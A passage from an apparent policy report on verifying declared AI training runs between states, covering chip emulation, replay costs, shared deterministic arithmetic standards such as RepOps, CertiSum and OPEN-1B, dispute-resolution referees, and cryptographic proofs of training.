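An emulator can reproduce a training step only if the step gives the same bits every time on the original chips. There is some evidence that training steps can do this. *TapeSAC* (2026) describes recomputing two blocks of a 397-billion-parameter model and getting identical outputs and gradients. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exactly replaying parts of fine-tuning runs for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on matching chips and software. Both papers tested repeatability on the same kind of hardware. Nobody appears to have emulated a full training step of a large model.

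The backward pass needs its own emulated kernels, and no emulator can reproduce the results of kernels whose atomic additions happen in a random order.

The optimiser looks easier to reproduce because it updates each weight separately, with no long sums. The exception is gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient if its length exceeds a limit. Computing that length requires a sum over every weight on every chip, so a single rounding difference in that sum can change all the weights.

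An emulator would also have to add gradients in the same order as the original run did. Some data centres use network switches that add gradients themselves, and engineers would have to probe those switches just as they probe the chips.

Mixture-of-experts models may need less new work. Cankaya read the code of one and concluded that it uses only operations the emulator already covers, but hasn't tested this.

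A 1,000-step segment of a large training run involves roughly 2 × 10^20 sums of 16 products, and one wrong sum could make an honest segment fail. An emulator that passes 10 million random tests could still have a true error rate as high as 3 in 10 million. In practice a chip follows a few fixed rules, so an emulator that has the rules right should be right nearly everywhere, but only tests on real training segments would show that it handles the rare cases.

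### How long a replay would take

Cankaya estimates that emulation takes at least ten times as much processor time as the plain arithmetic, but hasn't published a measured slowdown for the emulator, which is an unoptimised proof of concept. Based on that estimate, checking 3,200 conversations a day with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take about 30 server processors. Checking 32,000 conversations a day, each of 100,000 tokens, would take about 2,750.

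Badash and colleagues timed their emulator on an Apple M4 Pro, a laptop processor. Emulating an H100, it took 47 seconds to multiply two 4096 by 4096 matrices in half precision, more than 300,000 times as long as a real H100 needs at its peak speed. They hadn't optimised the emulator, and they suggest a version for GPUs.

A GPU version would still be slow, because the fast matrix unit can't change how it rounds. The emulator would have to use the chip's general-purpose cores instead. On an H100, these do about 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second, while the matrix unit does 989 trillion 16-bit operations. That difference alone would make the emulator about 15 times slower, and lining up and cutting off the digits takes extra steps. A total slowdown of 50 times is a reasonable guess.

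The table applies these figures to the earlier example, a 90-day run on 20,000 chips with 10,000 segments of 1,000 steps each. It assumes that the original chips were H100s running at 40% of their peak speed:

| Replay machines | One segment | 300 segments | 300 single steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 matched H100s | 7 hours | 90 days | 2 hours |
| 600 accelerators, emulating 50 times slower | 15 days | 12 years | 4.5 days |
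| 1,000 server processors, at Cankaya's factor of ten | 44 days | 36 years | 13 days |

At these speeds, the inspector could emulate single steps but not whole segments. For each chosen step, the party would recompute the state just before it from the last checkpoint stored before that point, and the inspector would emulate only that step. Loading a 10-terabyte checkpoint for each of the 300 steps at 10 gigabytes a second would add about three and a half days.

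If 1% of the steps were false, checking 300 single steps would give a 95% chance of finding a false one. A party that falsified only one step in a segment would be much harder to catch this way, so the facility would still need to look for unusually large jumps in the weights.

Emulation takes the least compute when it is used only to settle disputes. An inspector could replay training segments on its own chips, check that the results match within a tolerance, trace a suspicious segment to a single operation, and emulate only that operation. Even the slow laptop program can check one large matrix product in under a minute.

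### A few sample chips instead of a cluster

Engineers need to probe a chip only once. After they have the matrix unit's rules, the tables for the special circuits and the list of kernels, they can run the emulator without the chip. An inspector would need a few sample chips of each model and the relevant kernels, instead of a cluster of 600.

That would ease the export problem, since each side can already test a few of the other's chips and the tests involve no secret weights. The samples don't have to be the exact product the party used. In Cankaya's tests, an H200, which Washington will license for China, produced the same bits as an H100. But an A40 and an A100 produced different results though both are Ampere chips, so inspectors can't assume that one sample covers a whole generation.

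Emulation can also expose a trojan hidden in every chip of one make, because the emulator copies the chip's normal behaviour on processors that the inspector trusts. If the trojan changed the result of the declared run, the emulated result wouldn't match. A tampered sample chip could mislead the engineers who built the emulator, but honest runs would then probably fail, which wouldn't help the party that supplied the chip. The weights would still have to enter the inspector's machines, so the room would need the same protection against leaks.

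Kernels are harder to get than chips. To write the emulator before the replay, engineers would need to know the order in which the kernels add numbers. Nvidia or Huawei would have to disclose this for their closed kernels, and the developer would have to disclose it for its own. An emulator that reproduced the chip's machine instructions one by one could run the compiled kernels without anyone reading them, but it would be even slower.

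Inspectors should measure the special circuits in each chip generation when it comes out, because they can't do so once the chips stop working. They should also keep some chips in working order. If an emulated step doesn't match and the party blames the emulator, both sides can then run the disputed operation on a real chip and see which result it gives.

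## A common arithmetic standard for verifiable training

Emulators such as the one Badash and colleagues built copy the arithmetic of the developer's chips. The two sides could instead agree on a common arithmetic before a declared run begins, so that an Nvidia cluster and an Ascend cluster would produce checkpoints with the same hash. This would shift the extra computing from the inspector to the developer, which would have to train the whole model under the agreed rules.

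A commercial service can avoid the problem of different chips by tying each request to one GPU architecture, as Alves and colleagues do, but a treaty between two countries that make their own chips can't.

### What the rules would have to cover

The most complete set of such rules so far comes from Gensyn, an AI company that in 2026 trained a small language model so that outsiders could check any step of the run on their own machines. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, explain where ordinary processors, Nvidia GPUs and Apple GPUs disagree and which rule they chose in each case. The table includes most of their rules and adds a few from other systems:

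| What to fix | How results come to differ | A rule that removes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Formats and rounding | Some matrix units drop extra bits, others round them | One format for each operation, always rounding to the nearest value |
| Long sums | Each matrix unit groups the terms its own way | One order on every chip, or sums that never round |
| Multiplying, then adding | Some programs round twice, others once | Always round twice |
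| Numbers very close to zero | Apple GPUs turn them into zero, and Nvidia GPUs keep them by default | Turn them into zero everywhere |
| Exponentials and similar functions | Each chip has its own approximation | Return the representable number closest to the true value |
| Random numbers | The same seed gives different numbers on different chips | Calculate the number at position i from the seed and i alone |
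| Order of the training data | It depends on how many GPUs share the work | Number the pieces of text once, then share them out |
| Sums across chips | Network software picks the pattern | Always combine the same pairs, or add without rounding |
| Numbers that share a scale | Splitting a matrix between chips changes the groups | Group by position in the whole matrix |
| Ties between options | Programs may pick either | Pick the one that comes first in the list |

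Multiplying and adding needs a rule for when to round, because two programs can round at different points and get different results without either making a mistake. For example, a chip that keeps three digits might compute 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. A program that rounds the product first gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01, while one that rounds only at the end gets 0.0088.

When chips differ, Donaghy and colleagues usually adopt the behavior of the least capable one, because the others can reproduce it. Their model therefore treats tiny numbers as zero even on Nvidia chips, which can preserve them.

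### Where existing standards stop

IEEE 754 permits both answers in that example and doesn't specify the order in which to add the terms of a long sum. It recommends correctly rounded exponentials but doesn't require them, and it doesn't cover random numbers or networks. It doesn't define BF16 or the 8-bit and 4-bit formats that developers increasingly train in. GPU makers follow the standard more consistently for 32-bit arithmetic than for 16-bit.

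IEEE's P3109 working group has been developing a companion standard for short machine-learning formats. Its interim reports focus on 8-bit numbers and how to round the results of individual operations on them, so they wouldn't by themselves standardize the computation of long sums.

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared hardware designs, released its Microscaling (MX) specification in 2023. In the MXFP4 format, 32 four-bit numbers share one power-of-two scale. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the specification defines how a chip stores the numbers and what the exact sum of their products is. It lets chipmakers choose the precision, rounding and order of that sum, so two compliant chips can return different bits.

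This matters more as number formats use fewer bits. When Rhyner and colleagues split a model across four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many of its word choices changed in MXFP4 as in BF16.

### Adding in a fixed order

The simplest rule for long sums is to make every chip add in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a Gensyn library called RepOps that does this. Matrix multiplication uses three nested loops. The outer two pick which entry of the result to compute, and a chip can compute the entries in any order, or many at once, because they don't affect each other. The innermost loop adds up the products for one entry, and RepOps always runs it from the first term to the last.

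Arun and colleagues tested RepOps in 32-bit arithmetic on four Nvidia GPUs: a T4, an RTX 3090 and two versions of the A100. Large matrix products took about 35% longer than in PyTorch on the T4 and 60–70% longer on the RTX 3090, though the paper's introduction gives the overhead as less than 30%. Training a Llama model with about one billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on a T4. This version of RepOps could use only one GPU at a time.

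The slowdown is far larger in the formats that large developers use. Donaghy and colleagues found that training on eight H100s was 12 times slower with fixed-order BF16 kernels than with ordinary PyTorch. This is probably because those kernels, like emulators, can't use the fast matrix unit.

Fixing the order of operations still leaves differences between chips' built-in functions. *RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025) addresses both problems with an open-source Microsoft library that combines order-independent sums with correct rounding. Rhyner and colleagues note that the paper gives no figure for the slowdown. RepOps has since moved toward correct rounding too, and Gensyn's *Introducing REE* describes correctly rounded versions of key functions.

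Gensyn warns users that some results from earlier versions of its software may not reproduce in version 0.8.0. A treaty would therefore have to name one version of the rules for each run and keep it usable until the period for challenging that run ended. Donaghy and colleagues call RepOps proprietary, which is also a problem because each side would want to write its own kernels from a published specification and test them against the other's on public models.

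### A referee with a right answer

Verde is a method for settling disputes. Suppose two companies train the same model from the same data and report different results. A referee compares the hashes of their checkpoints to find the first training step where they differ, then compares hashes within that step to find the first operation where they differ. The referee recomputes that operation and rejects the result of whichever company got it wrong. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

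Only one of the two companies has to be honest, because shared arithmetic allows only one correct answer. If results were compared within a tolerance instead, a dispute could end in a committee vote, which depends on most members being honest. In a treaty, the inspected party and the inspector could take the companies' roles, and a neutral body with a single machine could be the referee. If the inspected party saved 20 checkpoints and narrowed each disagreement with 20 more, it would have to rerun less than 6% of the training.

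### Adding without rounding

If a chip adds numbers without rounding, their order doesn't affect the result. A chip can do this with a wide accumulator, which is a running total with enough binary digits to hold any possible sum. Every half-precision number is a whole multiple of 2^−24, so the chip can add them as integers, and 65504 − 65504 + 1 gives 1 in any order. The chip rounds once, after adding the last term.

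An exact total needs many bits, though. The product of two half-precision numbers is a multiple of 2^−48 and smaller than 2^32, so it takes 80 bits. Adding 4,096 such products takes 12 more bits, and the sign takes one, for 93 in all. BF16 covers a much wider range, so the same calculation gives 535 bits. Ordinary registers hold 32 or 64 bits, so software has to spread each total over multiple registers.

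ExBLAS, a library that sums exactly, can be up to 16 times slower than ordinary software on a matrix product, according to figures Rhyner and colleagues cite. ReproBLAS, from the University of California, Berkeley, gives a reproducible answer that may not be exact. It splits every number at the same fixed points on the scale, adds the pieces in a separate total for each range, and keeps only the totals for the few highest ranges. Its developers argue from earlier work that it would take 1.2 to 1.6 times as long as ordinary software, but they built it for ordinary processors. *det train*, a package on Hugging Face, applies wide accumulators to BF16 on two Nvidia GPUs. Its page reports the same bits when the sum is split 2, 4, 8 or 16 ways, but nobody else seems to have checked this.

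Rhyner and colleagues avoid most of this overhead because sums of four-bit products rarely need a total wider than 32 bits. An MXFP4 number is its block's scale times 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign. Doubled, these are whole numbers no larger than 12, so a product is at most 144. A 32-bit floating-point total holds every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly. If all the blocks have the same scale, 4,096 products add up to at most 589,824, so they can be added in any order without rounding. If one block's scale is 256 times another's, the sum could reach about 151 million and might round.

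Their system, CertiSum, therefore checks each result as follows:

1. While converting the matrices to four bits, it records the sum and the largest value of each row, ignoring signs.
2. It multiplies one row's sum by the other row's largest value, which gives an upper limit on the total. A sum of 3,000 and a largest value of 12 give 36,000.
3. If the limit is below 16,777,216, it accepts the answer from the chip's fast matrix unit, because every order gives the same bits.
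4. If not, it tries two closer but slower estimates of the limit.
5. If those fail too, it computes the sum again exactly.

The 32-bit total was precise enough for 99.2% of the results on educational web text. Attention and most gradient calculations fail the check so often that CertiSum skips it for them and uses the exact method.

Rhyner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, for 200 steps on AMD's MI350X and on Nvidia's GB200. The loss at every step and the final weights and optimiser state were bit-for-bit identical on the two chips. With each maker's usual kernels, the losses differed from the first step, typically by about 1% and at worst by 20%. In a separate test on AMD chips, changing the number of GPUs and how they divided the work every 40 steps did not change the result.

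This is the strongest evidence that chips from rival makers can train a large model identically. But the comparison between the two makers, both American, used one sequence of 4,096 tokens per step and at most four GPUs, and no sum spanned more than one GPU. Huawei's Ascend 950 also supports MXFP4, but nobody seems to have tried the method on it. An inspector would first have to confirm that the chip's matrix unit keeps a 32-bit total and leaves exact sums unchanged.

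### Calculating in whole numbers

Integers can be added without rounding, so the order of addition doesn't change the total. With 32-bit integers, (65504 − 65504) + 1 and 65504 + (−65504 + 1) both equal 1. To use integers in a neural network, software divides each number by a step size and rounds to the nearest whole number, so with a step of 0.01 the value 0.374 becomes 37. The chip multiplies and adds the whole numbers, and the software converts the total back to the original scale. Products of 8-bit integers are at most 16,384, so a 32-bit total can hold about 131,000 of them without overflowing.

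Karim (2026) runs trained models entirely in exact integer arithmetic, including the square roots and exponentials (*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic, and Verifiable Distributed Inference*). A language model with half a billion parameters gave the same hash on an Apple laptop chip and an AMD server processor. GLM-4.5-Air, with 107 billion parameters, gave the same hash at all 46 layers whether it ran on one machine or was split across three. On a GPU, Karim has shown bit-for-bit matches only for a single matrix product.

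Karim's published speed-ups compare the program with its own unoptimised version, and Karim doesn't claim that it is faster than floating point. The largest speed-up cut the time for 512 tokens on the smallest model from 134 seconds to 11. The paper is a preprint from a company that sells services built on the software, and its full logs aren't out yet.

Karim sets the step size from the largest value in each batch, so processing the same text in a different batch can change the result. A standard that avoids floating point still needs to fix the bit widths, rounding, overflow behaviour and schedule.

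### Does training in integers work?

OPEN-1B is the best evidence, although only part of its arithmetic uses integers. Its matrix products use 8-bit integers in both the forward and backward passes, while the weights, normalisation and optimiser use floating point with a fixed order of operations. Gensyn trained the 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100s. Anyone can replay a step on one machine, which simulates each of the 48 GPUs in turn. The replay tool supports Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors, but Rhyner and colleagues note that the OPEN-1B paper doesn't report a replay on a different number of devices.

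Using integers helped the run go faster, because a chip's matrix unit gives the same 8-bit sum whatever order it adds in. The run was still 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than ordinary PyTorch, not counting the hashing that Gensyn did after every step. It took 27.8 days, and PyTorch would have taken about four at its measured speed.

The model was also slightly worse, with a final training loss about 0.2 above that of a BF16 version with the same design and data. OPEN-1B's loss on held-out text fell by the same amount between 50 billion and 400 billion tokens, so the gap roughly equals the improvement from the last seven eighths of the run. The largest developers would be unlikely to accept a gap that large.

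At first, training also became unstable after about 2,000 steps, as the learned step sizes drifted until rounding errors swamped the weights. Gensyn had to recalculate the step sizes from the weights at every training step. Developers usually fix such problems by rounding up or down at random, which a replay can copy only if the random numbers follow the shared rule.

Freivalds' check on a distrusted chip would also need no allowance for rounding error if the chip's products were integers, or if they were CertiSum results that pass CertiSum's test.

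| System | How its sums agree | Tested on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepOps, 32-bit | Fixed order | Four Nvidia GPUs | 67% for training a small Llama on an A100 |
| RepOps, BF16 | Fixed order | H100 | 12 times, on eight GPUs |
| OPEN-1B | 8-bit integers inside a fixed order | H100 | 5.2 to 6.8 times |
| CertiSum | Exact, with the fast unit where it is safe | AMD and Nvidia | 12–77% over ordinary MXFP4 training, measured on AMD |
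| Karim's program | Integers throughout | Ordinary processors | Not compared with floating point |

### Who pays

In the earlier example of 20,000 chips running for 90 days, a 12% slowdown from common arithmetic would require about 2,400 extra chips to finish on time, costing about $70 million at $30,000 each. A 60% slowdown would require 12,000 extra chips, costing $360 million. Matched hardware for replaying 3% of the run would cost $18 million, so for a single run it is much cheaper for the inspector to buy the other side's chips. Common arithmetic makes more sense if the inspector can't get those chips or can't trust them.

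How much a common standard slows training depends on the number format the developer already uses. At the larger input sizes, CertiSum took between 0.81 and 1.00 times as long per step as ordinary BF16 training. A developer that still trains in BF16 could therefore switch without losing speed, but it would give up the larger gain from ordinary four-bit training. Making a run repeatable only on the developer's own chips slows training much less. Rhyner and colleagues list a 2% slowdown for Nvidia's deterministic training software, so most of the slowdown comes from matching the results of another maker's chip.

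Some developers already want fixed arithmetic rules because reinforcement learning suffers when the program that writes answers and the program that learns from them round differently. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) describes an "execution contract" that fixes every detail that affects rounding in both programs. The contract does not cover different makes of chip, so a treaty would ask developers to extend a practice they have begun to adopt.

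### Whose chips the rules would suit

A standard that fixed the order of addition would favour some chipmakers. If it grouped products in eights, as the A100 does, Nvidia's older chips could use their matrix units, but Huawei's, which add 16 at a time, could not. Requiring exact sums would favour neither, and it would leave engineers free to write faster kernels, since any kernel that adds exactly gives the right bits.

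The choice of format could still favour one side. MXFP4 runs natively on Nvidia's Blackwell and Huawei's 950, but not on the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence. A four-bit standard adopted today would suit American developers, who have plenty of Blackwells. Eight-bit integers would be fairer because older chips on both sides handle them, but the evidence so far suggests that they reduce speed and quality more.

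Seven companies, none of them Chinese, backed the MX formats when they were published: AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Huawei has since built MXFP8 and MXFP4 into the 950, though it also promotes its own format, HiFloat8. Even so, Beijing would probably want its companies to take part when the two sides decide how sums must be rounded. Nvidia also has a competing format, NVFP4, which Rhyner and colleagues think their method could handle with some changes.

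### Faster arithmetic in secret

A party could not train its declared model with faster arithmetic and pass it off as a canonical run, because the hashes wouldn't match. It would have to train the model again under the standard. But an undeclared run would not have to follow the standard, so it would be faster than an honest one, which slightly increases the incentive to hide it.

A party that is free to write faster kernels could also use them to hide computing. Suppose it tells inspectors that the canonical arithmetic makes its training runs take 60% longer, but it has private kernels that produce the same bits and take only 12% longer. It would finish the declared work in 70% of the declared chip time, which on a 20,000-chip cluster would free the equivalent of 6,000 chips for undeclared work. Inspectors estimating a data centre's spare capacity would need to see the party's fastest kernels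 or write equally good ones.

Developers would prefer to train at full speed and switch to the canonical arithmetic only to rerun the segments an inspector picks. The checkpoint committed at the end of each segment would then contain rounding from the fast arithmetic, so the rerun could match it only within a tolerance. This audit mode could still expose a faulty or tampered chip on either side, because the party's chips and the inspector's should get exactly the same result when both rerun the segment under the shared rules.

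As a compromise, the treaty could require the canonical arithmetic only for the largest runs, or only for the stages of training it restricts. The inspected party would have to know the boundary before it started training, and would have an incentive to keep its sensitive work just below that boundary.

### What proof systems would gain

A cryptographic proof of training would let a developer show that it had followed the rules without giving the inspector its weights. Most existing proof systems can handle only exact arithmetic on whole numbers. Developers who use them first convert the model to fixed-point numbers, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips did. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) accept this difference for running a finished model but not for training, where the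 aim is to prove what the chips computed.

Researchers have proposed a proof program that can check BF16 arithmetic. During training, the developer would publish hashes of intermediate results. When the inspector picks a step, the developer would rerun it on its own chips and give the program the values privately. The program would then check a random sample of the multiplications against the hashes. The researchers expect the scheme to add less than 10% to the cost of training and estimate that a working version would take about three years. Nobody has built it, and they list 13 open problems.

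A standard would let the same program check an American run and a Chinese run, without separate rules for each chip's order of addition. If the standard also used integers or exact sums, the program wouldn't have to follow any particular order, and the older proof systems could cover the matrix products as the chips actually computed them. The floating-point parts of a run like OPEN-1B, such as the optimiser, would still need the newer proof systems.

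Sums across chips are the hardest part of the proposal. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues find that the available deterministic settings reduce network bandwidth by 64–89% when a developer splits one matrix over several GPUs. The network could add exact partial sums in any order without changing the result, but each number would take four or eight bytes to send, compared with two for BF16.

Proofs are still slow. One of the fastest systems takes up to 15 minutes to prove a single forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. Proving one operation is more realistic, and a referee in Verde only has to recompute one operation. With a proof, the referee could settle a dispute without seeing any of the weights.
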